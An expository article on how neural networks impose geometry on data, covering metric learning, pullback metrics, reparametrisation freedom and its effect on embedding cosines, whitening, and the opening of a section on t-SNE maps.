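# Reading the geometry a neural network imposes on its data

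## What it means for a model to impose a geometry on data

A trained neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding* or representation, before it produces an answer. The input may be a photograph, a protein sequence or a measurement of which genes are active in a cell. The numbers can serve as coordinates, so each input becomes a point in a space, at some distance from every other input. The geometry of an embedding consists of these distances and the angles and shapes that follow from them. Scientists have begun to use this geometry to infer things about the inputs, such as which proteins do similar jobs or which cells are developing into which others.

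A road atlas embeds each town as two numbers, its positions along the north and east axes, and towns that are close on the page are close on the ground. The embeddings of biological models typically have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and their axes have no names. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody could identify which number represents the polarity of an amino acid, and that a single number may combine several properties. The distances between points are therefore the obvious thing to read.

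### What scientists hope to learn

Biologists want a learned distance partly because their raw data lack a natural one. Gilpin (2025), in *The cell as a token*, notes that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two cells' gene activity, and that the clusters a program finds depend on the measure its user picks. Models trained on very large collections offer a distance based on patterns across the whole collection. Cai and colleagues report that in ESM2, a model that learned protein sequences by filling in hidden amino acids, proteins with similar structure or function lie near one another even when their sequences differ. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes a structure that follows the development of blood cells inside scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. Pearce and colleagues, cited in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell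 foundation models* (2026), found traces of the evolutionary tree in the embeddings of a DNA model.

If a model's internal arrangement reflects real regulation and kinship, researchers could use it to discover biology that nobody has measured yet. If it does not, claims about biological knowledge in these models "rest on fragile ground", according to *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* The two cases are hard to tell apart. Gilpin observes that an embedding that matches known biology exactly may be accurate but useless for discovery, while one that departs from known biology could be showing something new or could be wrong. *Decoding viral protein sequences by large language models* shows that the spike proteins of ten coronavirus lineages fall into groups that agree with their known family tree. This agreement is a good check on the embeddings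 but not a discovery, since virologists already had the tree.

A meaningful distance in an embedding may also have been present in the data already, with the model adding nothing. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, took gene activity in the testis cells of eight mammals, rescaled each cell by the rank order of its own genes, and averaged the cells of each species into one vector. They compared species by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths. Similarity to humans fell steeply with evolutionary distance (a rank correlation of −0.876), and this evolutionary signal was much stronger than in the embeddings of TranscriptFormer, a large trained model.

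### Choosing a distance

A *metric* is a rule that gives the distance between two points. The distance must be zero only from a point to itself, it must be the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point must never make the trip shorter. Many rules meet these conditions. For example, if one Manhattan corner is three blocks east and four blocks north of another, the distance between them is 5 blocks in a straight line, called the Euclidean distance, and 7 blocks along the streets.

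Euclidean distance on raw data is often a poor guide to similarity. In Heidelberg University's *The Geometry Hidden in Data*, Yara Elshiaty treats each photograph as a list of pixel colours and compares three: a cottage from the front, the same cottage from the side, and cows in a meadow. The front view is closer to the cow photograph than to the side view, because the front view and the cow photograph are both mostly green.

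The choice of units also affects which data points are closest. Suppose one patient is 1.60 m tall and weighs 60 kg, a second is 1.90 m and 60 kg, and a third is 1.60 m and 62 kg. With heights in metres, the second patient is 0.3 from the first and the third is 2 away, so the second is closer despite being much taller. With heights in centimetres, the distances are 30 and 2, so the third is closer. *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) gives changing units as a reason to learn a transformation of the data before comparing neighbours.

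### The linear case: one ruler everywhere

The simplest model that imposes a geometry multiplies every input x by a fixed matrix W, so that the embedding of x is Wx. The squared distance between two embedded points is then

(Wx − Wy)ᵀ(Wx − Wy) = (x − y)ᵀ WᵀW (x − y),

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Everything about the distance sits in the single matrix M = WᵀW. A distance of this form is a *Mahalanobis distance*: one fixed matrix weights and mixes the input variables, in the same way everywhere. One can picture graph paper printed on rubber. Pull it evenly, and every little square turns into the same little parallelogram.

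For example, the matrix W = diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first variable and halves the second, which gives M = diag(4, 0.25). A unit step along the first variable then has length 2, and a unit step along the second has length 0.5, wherever the step starts. The points at distance 1 from any given point form the same ellipse, which extends half a unit from its center along the first variable and two units along the second.

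Mixing appears once W has entries off the diagonal. Let W send (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x2). The steps (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have ordinary length 1.41. The map takes (1, 1) to (2, 1), of length 2.24, and (1, −1) to (0, −1), of length 1. Such a model reacts more than twice as strongly when the two variables rise together as when one rises and the other falls, and no list of weights for the separate variables would reveal it. If W has fewer rows than there are input variables, some differences vanish altogether: distinct inputs land on the same point. (M then gives what mathematicians call a pseudo-distance, since two different inputs can be at distance zero.)

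In 1936, Mahalanobis set M to the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, so that a difference counts for less along directions in which the data vary a lot. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, point out that machine-learning researchers use the term "Mahalanobis distance" more loosely, for any M that never makes a squared distance negative. Every such M factors as WᵀW for some W, so choosing a Mahalanobis distance amounts to choosing a linear embedding. *metric-learn* (2019), which presents a Python library of these methods, describes it this way.

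### Metric learning, or how the distance became something to read

If M is just a matrix, a computer can fit it. This is called *metric learning*, a field that Bellet and colleagues date to a 2002 paper by Xing and colleagues. The user supplies pairs of examples that should be similar and pairs that should be dissimilar. Xing and colleagues looked for the M that maximizes the sum of distances between dissimilar pairs while keeping the sum of squared distances between similar pairs at or below 1. Without this cap, one could increase every distance by scaling up M. The problem is also convex, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Many later methods use triplets instead ("a should be closer to b than to c") or focus on each point's nearest neighbours.

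The fitted distance is explicit, which makes it attractive to scientists. Biehl, Bunte and Schneider (2013), in *Analysis of Flow Cytometry Data by Matrix Relevance Learning Vector Quantization*, used a fitted distance to diagnose acute myeloid leukaemia from blood and bone marrow samples. They described each person by six summary statistics for each of 31 cell markers, or 186 numbers in all. From 179 people with known diagnoses, 23 of them leukaemia patients, they fitted a typical patient, a typical non-patient and a single 186-by-186 matrix for measuring how far anyone is from either. They then ranked 180 new people by relative closeness to the typical patient. The 20 people in this group who had leukaemia filled the top 20 places.

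They then looked for large entries on the matrix's diagonal. Because they had already put all features on a common scale, a large entry meant that the feature weighed heavily in the comparison. Seven markers stood out, several of which leukaemia researchers had already discussed.

Even here, in about the most readable setting there is, the reading needs care. When features are strongly correlated, many different matrices give identical distances on the training data, so Biehl and colleagues first had to strip out the part of the matrix that the data left undetermined. And high relevance did not mean that the rest was useless. With only the 18 most relevant features the classifier stayed close to perfect, but it also did very well with only the next 18, and with the 18 after those. The matrix records how this model compares people, and other comparisons would have worked too. (Several other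 teams in the same challenge also made no errors, with quite different methods.)

The approach is still in use. In *Endocrine and metabolic determinants of cardiometabolic risk in mild autonomous cortisol secretion*, Prete, Abdi and colleagues (2026) used learned distances of this kind to rank steroids and other metabolites by how well they separate the grades of cortisol excess in 1,305 patients with benign adrenal tumours.

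### The nonlinear case: a ruler that changes from place to place

A deep network alternates matrix multiplications with bends, and the bends change the picture. A small example shows how. Let

f(x1, x2) = (tanh(3·x1), x2).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, steep around zero and almost flat further out, where it levels off at 1 and −1. The second variable passes through untouched, so a step of 0.1 along x2 always measures 0.1. Along x1 the length depends on where the step begins:

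| Step of 0.1 along x1, starting at | Length after the map | Slope of the map at the start |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0.29 | 3 |
| x1 = 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| x1 = 1 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

No single matrix M can produce this column of lengths. Its top-left entry would have to be about 8.5 to match the step at x1 = 0 and about 0.0005 to match the step at x1 = 1. The statement "the model weights the first variable three times as heavily as the second" is therefore true near zero but wrong by a factor of a hundred at x1 = 1. Further out, the first variable has little effect, and the model maps inputs with x1 equal to 1, 2 and 5 to points within 0.005 of one another.

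The *Jacobian*, the matrix of the map's first derivatives, replaces W. Its entries give the rate at which each output changes with each input. If we zoom in on a smooth map around a point x until it looks straight, the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix that describes it there. In the example, it is diag(3, 1) at x1 = 0 and roughly diag(0.03, 1) at x1 = 1. A small step v from x has squared length of about vᵀ J(x)ᵀJ(x) v, which is the linear formula with J(x) in place of W. Mathematicians call this position-dependent rule the pullback metric. The formula is exact only in the limit of tiny steps. For the step of 0.1 from zero, it gives a length of 0.30, while the true length is 0.29.

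The word "metric" also means a rule for the length of a small step at a given point. Gruffaz and Sassen (2025), in *Riemannian Metric Learning*, show why such a rule can be necessary. They use nearest neighbours to classify points from two classes that wind around each other in a spiral. A distance that varies from place to place separates the classes, while the Euclidean distance and a distance defined by a single learned matrix both fail.

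Long distances follow from short ones by addition. If G(x) is the matrix in force at x, a path γ that runs from one point to another as t goes from 0 to 1 has length

∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt,

where γ′(t) is the velocity along the path, and the distance between the two points is the length of the shortest such path. Where G is constant, the shortest paths are straight lines and the Mahalanobis distance returns. In the tanh example the trip from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1 has length 0.995, and the first three tenths of the way already use up 0.72 of it. Hikers know the effect from walking between villages: a ridge between two of them can put a long walk where the flat map shows a short line.

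### Manifolds and the distance along them

Embedded data tend to gather near a *manifold* rather than fill the space around them. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat up close, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. In cell data, Gilpin lists rings for the cycle of cell division and for daily rhythms, and branches for lineages of developing cells, with blood cells forming a pitchfork. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. For gene activity, Gilpin puts this typically at around ten, compared with about 100,000 measured genes.

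Two points on a manifold have a straight-line distance, measured through the surrounding space, and a *geodesic distance*, the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold. On a ring of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line and about 3.14 apart along the ring. If the ring is the cell cycle, the path along it passes through stages that cells go through, while the straight line crosses a region where there are no cells.

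The straight-line distance between two points can be much shorter than the distance along the surface they lie on. On a Swiss roll, two spots on neighbouring turns of the sponge are a few millimetres apart through the cream, but an ant that keeps to the sponge has to walk a full turn to get from one to the other. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, use the Swiss roll to distinguish *intrinsic* geometry, the lengths and angles along the sheet, from *extrinsic* geometry, the way the sheet sits in the space around it. Rolling up a flat sheet without stretching it changes its extrinsic geometry but not its intrinsic geometry.

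### Sensitivity and arrangement

People often conflate two aspects of an embedding's geometry. The first is sensitivity, meaning which differences between inputs change the embedding, and the Jacobian measures this at each point. The second is the arrangement of the embedded points relative to one another, which one can study without knowing anything about the map that produced them.

In the linear case, a single matrix determines both how the embedded points are arranged and how the embedding responds to small changes in the input, which is perhaps why the two are easy to confuse. In general, neither determines the other. Suppose the data are the four numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. One model leaves each number x as it is, and another sends x to x + 0.5·sin(2πx). The sine is zero at every whole number, so both models put the four points in exactly the same places, and comparing the embedded points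 can't distinguish the models. But when x moves from 1 to 1.01, the embedding moves by 0.01 in the first model and by 0.041 in the second. The Swiss roll is an example of the opposite case. A small step along the sheet has the same length whether the sheet is flat or rolled, but the points are arranged quite differently.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* that networks with similar global structure can differ strikingly in their local geometry. They cite a 2017 experiment in which Berardino and colleagues took several vision models that fitted human ratings of image quality equally well and computed the image distortions to which each model was most and least sensitive. The distortions differed a good deal between models, and people's judgments of how severe they looked varied substantially. Yavari and Zamani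 Esfahlani (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Activation Alignment* that agreement between two networks on the standard scores for comparing embeddings does not establish that they respond to the same small changes.

Claims about a model's sensitivity need different evidence from claims about how it arranges data. "The model ignores this gene" is a claim about sensitivity, so a plot of embedded cells cannot establish it. A list of the genes that most affect the output likewise cannot establish that two cell types are close relatives, because that claim is about arrangement.

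### Why a deep network is harder to read than a matrix

A linear model applies the same metric everywhere, and one can study it by printing the weight matrix W. In a deep network the metric varies with position, so what a scientist learns about it at one cell or protein may not hold at another. The structure is also high-dimensional and curved, so straight lines between points can mislead and no two-dimensional plot shows all of it. Finally, the coordinates are partly arbitrary. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two equally accurate networks that encode the same Persian cat, one as 512 numbers and the other as 2,048 quite different ones. Even within a single network, one can often stretch or skew the stored coordinates, and so change the distances between points, without changing any prediction.

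## Checking whether an embedding's distances are fixed by the model

Stretching an embedding without changing any prediction takes one line of algebra. Suppose a network turns an input into an embedding h and then multiplies h by a matrix W to get its outputs. Choose any invertible matrix D, meaning one whose effect a second matrix, D⁻¹, can undo. Store Dh in place of h, and put WD⁻¹ in place of W. The new outputs are

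(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh,

which are the old outputs, for every input.

Two inputs are enough to show how this affects the geometry. Let their embeddings be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let W = (2, 1), so the outputs are 3 and 1.

| D | Embeddings | New readout | Outputs | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| diag(3, 1) | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
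| diag(1, 3) | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | 6 | −0.8 |

By cosine similarity, the two inputs look unrelated in the first row, closely related in the second and nearly opposite in the third. Nearest neighbours can change as well. A third input at (2.5, 1) is 1.5 away from (1, 1), closer than (1, −1) is. Applying D = diag(3, 1) increases that distance to 4.5, which makes (1, −1) the closer neighbour.

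A model's *reparametrisation freedom*, which some papers call gauge freedom, is the set of coordinate changes that leave all its outputs the same. Ordinary distances between the stretched embeddings Dh equal Mahalanobis distances between the original embeddings h with matrix M = DᵀD. So anyone who takes ordinary distances between stored embeddings has picked one M out of infinitely many that are equally consistent with the model's predictions.

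Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give identical output scores on every input and whose final embeddings both have d dimensions. They prove that if the embeddings spread over all d dimensions and both readout matrices have rank d, exactly one invertible linear map carries one embedding to the other. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the map may include a shift. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) credits an earlier result of this kind to Roeder and colleagues in 2021. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the distribution a model has learned determines it uniquely. Under these conditions, the final embedding is identifiable up to an invertible linear map and possibly a shift.

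Replacing h with Dh doesn't affect some claims. A linear probe is a weighted sum that predicts a known property from an embedding. If one works on h, another with adjusted weights gives the same scores on Dh, so the claim "A linear probe can recover the polarity of an amino acid" is true of every version of the model or of none. Angles and distances, however, can differ between versions. The rank condition also matters. A classifier with ten classes has a readout of rank at most 10, so if its embedding has 128 numbers, the points can move along at least 118 directions without changing the outputs.

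### A linear model with unreadable embeddings

One can interpret a linear model by printing its matrix, but only the matrix that maps input to output. If the model applies two matrices in a row, the embeddings between them may mean very little.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for a simple recommender system. The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, and the model approximates X by XABᵀ. Here A and B have one row per item and k columns. A row of B is an item's embedding and a row of XA is a user's, and the dot product of the two is the predicted score. Like most such models, this one needs a penalty against overfitting, and Steck and his co-authors compare two common ones:

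1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The double bars stand for the sum of all squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the first objective, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ, so multiplying a column of A by 100 and dividing the same column of B by 100 changes nothing. The second objective penalises A and B separately, so the same rescaling can change the penalty. In the smallest possible case, A and B are single numbers a and b, X is 1, and the product ab has to be 6. The first penalty is then 36 for (1, 6), for (2, 3) and for (100, 0.06). The second is 37 for (1, 6) and 13 for (2, 3), and its minimum is 12, when both numbers are about 2.45. In the full model, the second penalty leaves only rotations of the embedding free, and rotations don't affect cosines.

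The most striking case is an embedding with as many dimensions as there are items. Under the first objective, two permitted scalings then give the same recommendations but quite different item cosines. One makes all the item embeddings perpendicular to one another, so the cosine between any two films is 0 and no film resembles another. The other makes the similarities between users equal to those in the raw data, as if no learning had taken place.

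For a more realistic test, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and fitted embeddings of rank 50. They plotted the cosines between items under three scalings that the first objective allows, and also for the second objective. The clusters are much clearer in some plots than in others, though none of the scalings was extreme. The researchers compared the plots by eye, and they used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of true similarity for real items.

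The first objective is equivalent to training with randomly deleted inputs, and Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which it predicted unseen data better than the second, so choosing it isn't simply a beginner's mistake. The second objective gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues consider it an open question whether those are the best ones for judging similarity.

All of these models are linear, and the product ABᵀ is readable in each. It records how much each item in a user's history raises the score of every other item, and both objectives determine it. One of the remedies that Steck and colleagues propose is therefore to compare users by their rows in XABᵀ, in the original space, rather than by their embeddings. The fitted distances of metric learning avoid this problem because the training objective contains the distances themselves, whereas a recommender's objective contains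 only the scores. Metric learning therefore determines the matrix M = WᵀW, except in directions that the data leave open.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the hidden layer of any two-layer linear network can vary without changing the network's output. If training penalises only the product of the two weight matrices, the hidden layer can take almost any shape. They demonstrated this by arranging the hidden vectors for a small task into the outline of an elephant. If training minimises the squared weights of each matrix separately, the similarities between hidden vectors are uniquely determined. They also rearranged the hidden activations of a nonlinear digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons, turning its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set.

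### How much the neighbours change

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) examines how much an ordinary change of coordinates disturbs an ordinary analysis. Cain trained two small image classifiers, one on small images of handwritten digits (the Digits dataset) and the other on photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). He then inserted an invertible matrix D after a hidden layer and replaced the final layer's weights, W, with WD⁻¹. The output scores changed by about 0.00001, which is rounding error, and every predicted label stayed the same.

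The cosine between two inputs changed by 0.133 on average for Digits and by 0.050 for CIFAR-10. Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and computed the Jaccard overlap of the two lists. This is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members across the two. The overlap averaged about 0.72 for both networks.

Cain takes the overlap of 0.72 to mean that roughly 28% of neighbours changed, which is too high. The overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. Two lists of ten that share s neighbours contain 20 − s distinct ones, so s/(20 − s) = 0.72 and s is about 8.4. About 1.6 of the ten neighbours are new, or 16%. Since 0.72 is an average over many inputs, the true share could be somewhat higher, but it could reach 28% only if every input kept either all of its neighbours or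 none.

The effect on cosines and nearest neighbours depends on how unevenly D stretches the space. Cain varied the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch that D applies. At a ratio of 1, D is a rotation and no cosine changes. At a ratio of 20, the average change in cosine for CIFAR-10 was 0.08, and 37% of the images got a new nearest neighbour.

The experiment shows that a model's predictions can stay the same while the nearest neighbours change. Because Cain chose these matrices, it doesn't show whether two training runs would ever differ by a stretch of 20. The same method can test a claim about an embedding with little computation, by applying a few moderate stretches and repeating the analysis. If the claim still holds, there is no need to argue about which coordinates are right.

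### Does training on a sphere settle it?

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the algebra of Steck and his co-authors but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. Many current encoders of text and images scale each embedding to length 1 during training, which puts every point on a unit sphere, and the loss depends on the angles between points. The squared distance between two points is then 2 − 2·cosine, so cosine and Euclidean distance rank neighbours identically. Bouhsine argues that the embeddings also can't be rescaled arbitrarily, because a stretch would push points off the sphere. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already altered the angles.

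Most of this is right, but the proof has a gap. Let a rescaling multiply coordinate i by sᵢ. If an embedding b has length 1 both before and after, then

(s₁² − 1)b₁² + (s₂² − 1)b₂² + … = 0.

A stretched coordinate gives a positive term and a shrunken one gives a negative term. These can cancel, so the terms don't all have to be zero, contrary to Bouhsine's conclusion. For example, the unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1, but their cosine has gone from 0 to 0.5.

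Adding items can rule out rescaling, because each item adds an equation of the kind above, in which the k unknowns are the squared scale factors. Once k items have linearly independent lists of squared coordinates, the only solution sets every squared factor to 1. The two vectors in the counterexample have the same squared coordinates, so they supply one equation for two unknowns. Rotations and reflections always remain possible because they keep every length at 1, but they don't change cosines. Excluding every other invertible D takes k(k+1)/2 items in general position, because the symmetric matrix DᵀD has that many separate entries. This is 1,275 items for an embedding of 50 numbers and 295,296 for one of 768. An encoder trained on hundreds of millions of sentences easily meets this requirement, but a model with a few thousand proteins and a wide embedding might not.

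The defence therefore holds for large encoders trained this way, and their cosines are determined by what they have learned. But the same cosine can still indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared text encoders on the same sentence pairs and found that a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. Both encoders' rankings of the pairs are usable, but a threshold taken from one encoder fails on the other.

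### Which changes a network's architecture allows

Cain's procedure adds a matrix that the original network did not have. Within a given architecture, an earlier layer has to produce Dh without that matrix, and often it can't. Whether it can depends on the last step before the embedding. If that step is a matrix multiplication, its matrix can absorb any D, so the choice of D remains completely free.

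If the last step is a nonlinearity that acts on each number separately, the embedding can be changed in far fewer ways without changing the network's output. Take ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Tripling a number before ReLU triples the result, so each neuron can be rescaled by any positive factor and the next layer can undo it. But the next layer can't undo mixing between neurons. Suppose D sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₁ + z₂, z₂). Without D, ReLU sends the vectors (1, −1) and (0, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 0), which are still different. If D is applied first, both become (0, 0) after ReLU, and no later layer can recover the difference.

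*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives a general method for finding which linear changes pass through a given nonlinearity. Reordering the neurons is always possible and leaves distances unchanged. Tanh otherwise allows only sign flips. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, allow no rescaling.

The distances in a wide GELU network can also change while its function stays the same. This happens if you split a neuron into two copies and halve the outgoing weights of each, or add a neuron with zero outgoing weights. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and found that the function-preserving changes they catalogued all reduce to adding, duplicating and scaling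 features. The range of possible geometries grows with width. Take a ReLU network and P inputs in general position, where P is at most one more than the number of input variables. For any target set of similarities between those inputs, some network that computes the same function has similarities that correlate almost perfectly with the target, and another has similarities that correlate almost perfectly negatively. The width required is large but finite. For 100 images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

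Transformers, the architecture behind language models and most large biological ones, need separate treatment because the ways an embedding can change without changing the model's output depend on where in the network it is taken. Each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back. Many transformers rescale this vector before each layer with RMSNorm, which divides it by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the vector doesn't change its root mean square. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews how this allows the whole stream to be rotated, provided the neighbouring weight matrices first absorb the learned scale factors that RMSNorm also applies. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation must be applied to the input embeddings, every layer and the output head. If the scale factors are left in place and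 all differ, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that the only changes still allowed are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. None of these changes affects cosines or distances.

This protection applies only within the residual stream. The last RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a scale factor, and the output matrix is then applied to the result. Doubling one of these factors and halving the matching column of the output matrix leaves the model's output unchanged. Embeddings are often taken just after the scale factors are applied, and these can therefore be rescaled, unless the model reuses the output matrix as its table of input embeddings. Attention allows even more freedom. It compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors through their dot product, so any invertible linear change to the queries can be canceled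 by a compensating change to the keys. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point to a published method that discards stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function could lead this method to discard different keys.

### Training picks one set of coordinates

A biologist may well object that nobody inserts a matrix D into a protein model, and that training produced one particular set of weights. On this view, if the model's coordinates were random, it would be hard to explain why proteins with similar structure end up close together in ESM2, or why so many published applications of cosine similarity work.

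This is a fair reply, and some theory supports it. Most networks are trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and so acts much like Steck's second objective. For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, all versions of a function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same similarities. Copies of neurons then make no difference, and idle neurons disappear. Each feature affects the geometry according to its contribution to the output, as one would want from an embedding. Braun and colleagues reach a similar result by another route. They find that in linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights selects a particular geometry, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

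The optimiser also affects which geometry a network learns. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) argue in *Neural Thermodynamics* that this noise removes continuous freedoms such as rescaling but keeps discrete ones such as reordering. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) give an extreme example in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They take a stack of linear layers between fixed matrices and treat the noise as a small extra penalty on steep gradients. Almost all of the best solutions have different geometries, but the ones this penalty selects agree up to rotation and overall scale, even between networks that differ in depth and width and receive the data in different linear encodings.

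These results are only partly reassuring, because they cover just linear stacks and single hidden layers, and the forces that select a geometry can conflict. Weight decay balances the sizes of the weights in neighbouring layers, while gradient noise balances the sizes of their gradients, and Ziyin and Chuang note that these two effects often oppose each other. A geometry that depends on the strength of the weight decay isn't random, but it reflects how the model was trained as well as the proteins themselves.

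Training can also produce a systematic geometry that partly reflects the wrong property, such as how often a word occurs. Language models' embeddings tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review evidence that word frequency and syntax contribute to this pattern. In two families of models, Pythia and SmolLM2, they found that the embeddings of frequent tokens (words or pieces of words) stayed closer to their average position during training than those of rare tokens. The correlation between log frequency and distance from that position was about −0.5. The effect was much weaker in a third family, EuroBERT.

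Yao and colleagues seem right about how to interpret the distances in a trained model. The distances are facts about that model's weights and the procedure that produced them. They could have been different, which doesn't mean they are random, but anyone who wants to attribute them to something more general, such as the function the model computes or the underlying biology, has to show that they recur over several training runs.

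### Whitening as an open choice

One can also fix the coordinates by a stated rule. The most common rule is *whitening*. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings over a dataset, subtract the mean, and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). Every direction then has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The squared distance between two whitened embeddings is

(h − h′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − h′),

which is the distance that Mahalanobis proposed in 1936, applied to an embedding. If someone replaces h by Dh, the difference becomes D(h − h′) and the covariance becomes DΣDᵀ, and the two D's cancel. So whitened distances are the same for every invertible D. In the example of (1, 1) and (1, −1), suppose that the dataset also contains (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The covariance is then the identity, and whitening after D = diag(3, 1) simply divides the first coordinate by 3 again.

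Whitening gives a unique set of distances, but not necessarily the correct one. The result depends on the dataset, so whitening over blood cells and whitening over all cells give different distances between the same two blood cells. Whitening also weights every direction equally, including those that may hold mostly noise. In Cain's Digits network the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnified the weakest direction about 49 times relative to the strongest. Finally, Bernas and colleagues cite work suggesting that embeddings spread perfectly evenly across directions can conflict with clustering and linear classification, which is a problem if one is looking for clusters.

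The third drawback of whitening is that it needs many more data points than dimensions. With 500 cells in general position and an embedding of 512 numbers, whitening within the directions that the cells span puts every cell at exactly the same distance from every other. More generally, a measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map can't distinguish embeddings at all when they have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues published this result in 2019, and Yao and colleagues cite it.

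*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another rule, Park and colleagues' "causal inner product", which puts a language model's context embeddings and token embeddings into one shared space without changing its output probabilities. You can also skip the embedding and measure distances between the outputs Wh. The choice of D doesn't affect these outputs, but they contain only what the model was trained to predict.

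The table lists the freedom that remains in each setting (middle column) and the measures that are "safe", meaning that this freedom can't change them.

| Training objective, or place where one takes the embedding | Remaining freedom | Safe measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on outputs that a linear layer reads; no penalty, or a penalty on the product of the matrices only | Any invertible linear map | Distances between outputs; success of unpenalised linear probes; whitened distances |
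| Two-matrix linear model with a separate penalty on each factor | Rotation and reflection | Cosines, distances and neighbours, though the penalty helps to set them |
| Loss on cosines between unit-length embeddings, with enough items in general position | Rotation and reflection | Cosines, distances and neighbours |
| Loss on the distances themselves (metric learning) | Rotation, reflection and shift | Distances and neighbours, but not cosines |
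| Hidden layer just after ReLU, without weight decay | Reordering and positive rescaling of neurons; with spare width, also copies and idle neurons | Which inputs activate a given neuron, and how it ranks them |
| Hidden layer just after tanh | Reordering and sign flips; with spare width, also copies and idle neurons | Cosines and distances, if there are no copies or idle neurons |
| Residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm | One rotation or reflection, shared by all layers | Cosines, distances and neighbours |
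| Queries and keys in standard attention | An invertible map on the queries, with the opposite map on the keys | Dot products between a query and a key |
| Any of these, after whitening on a stated dataset much larger than the number of dimensions | Rotation and reflection, if the original freedom was an invertible linear map | Cosines and distances, relative to that dataset |

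## Reading two-dimensional maps of an embedding

Nobody can plot 768 coordinates on a page, so most people first look at an embedding through a flat map of it. The oldest common method, principal component analysis (PCA), projects the points onto the two perpendicular directions along which they vary most. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business still use simple linear maps like this far more often than newer ones. In single-cell biology, however, the usual choices are t-SNE, from 2008, and UMAP, from 2018. Both produce neat islands of points, which readers easily take for natural groups. (Papers on these methods often call the flat picture itself an "embedding", which is confusing when the data are already a model's embeddings.)

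### What t-SNE optimises

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, starts by replacing distances with probabilities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between points i and j in the full space. The probability that j counts as a neighbour of i is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

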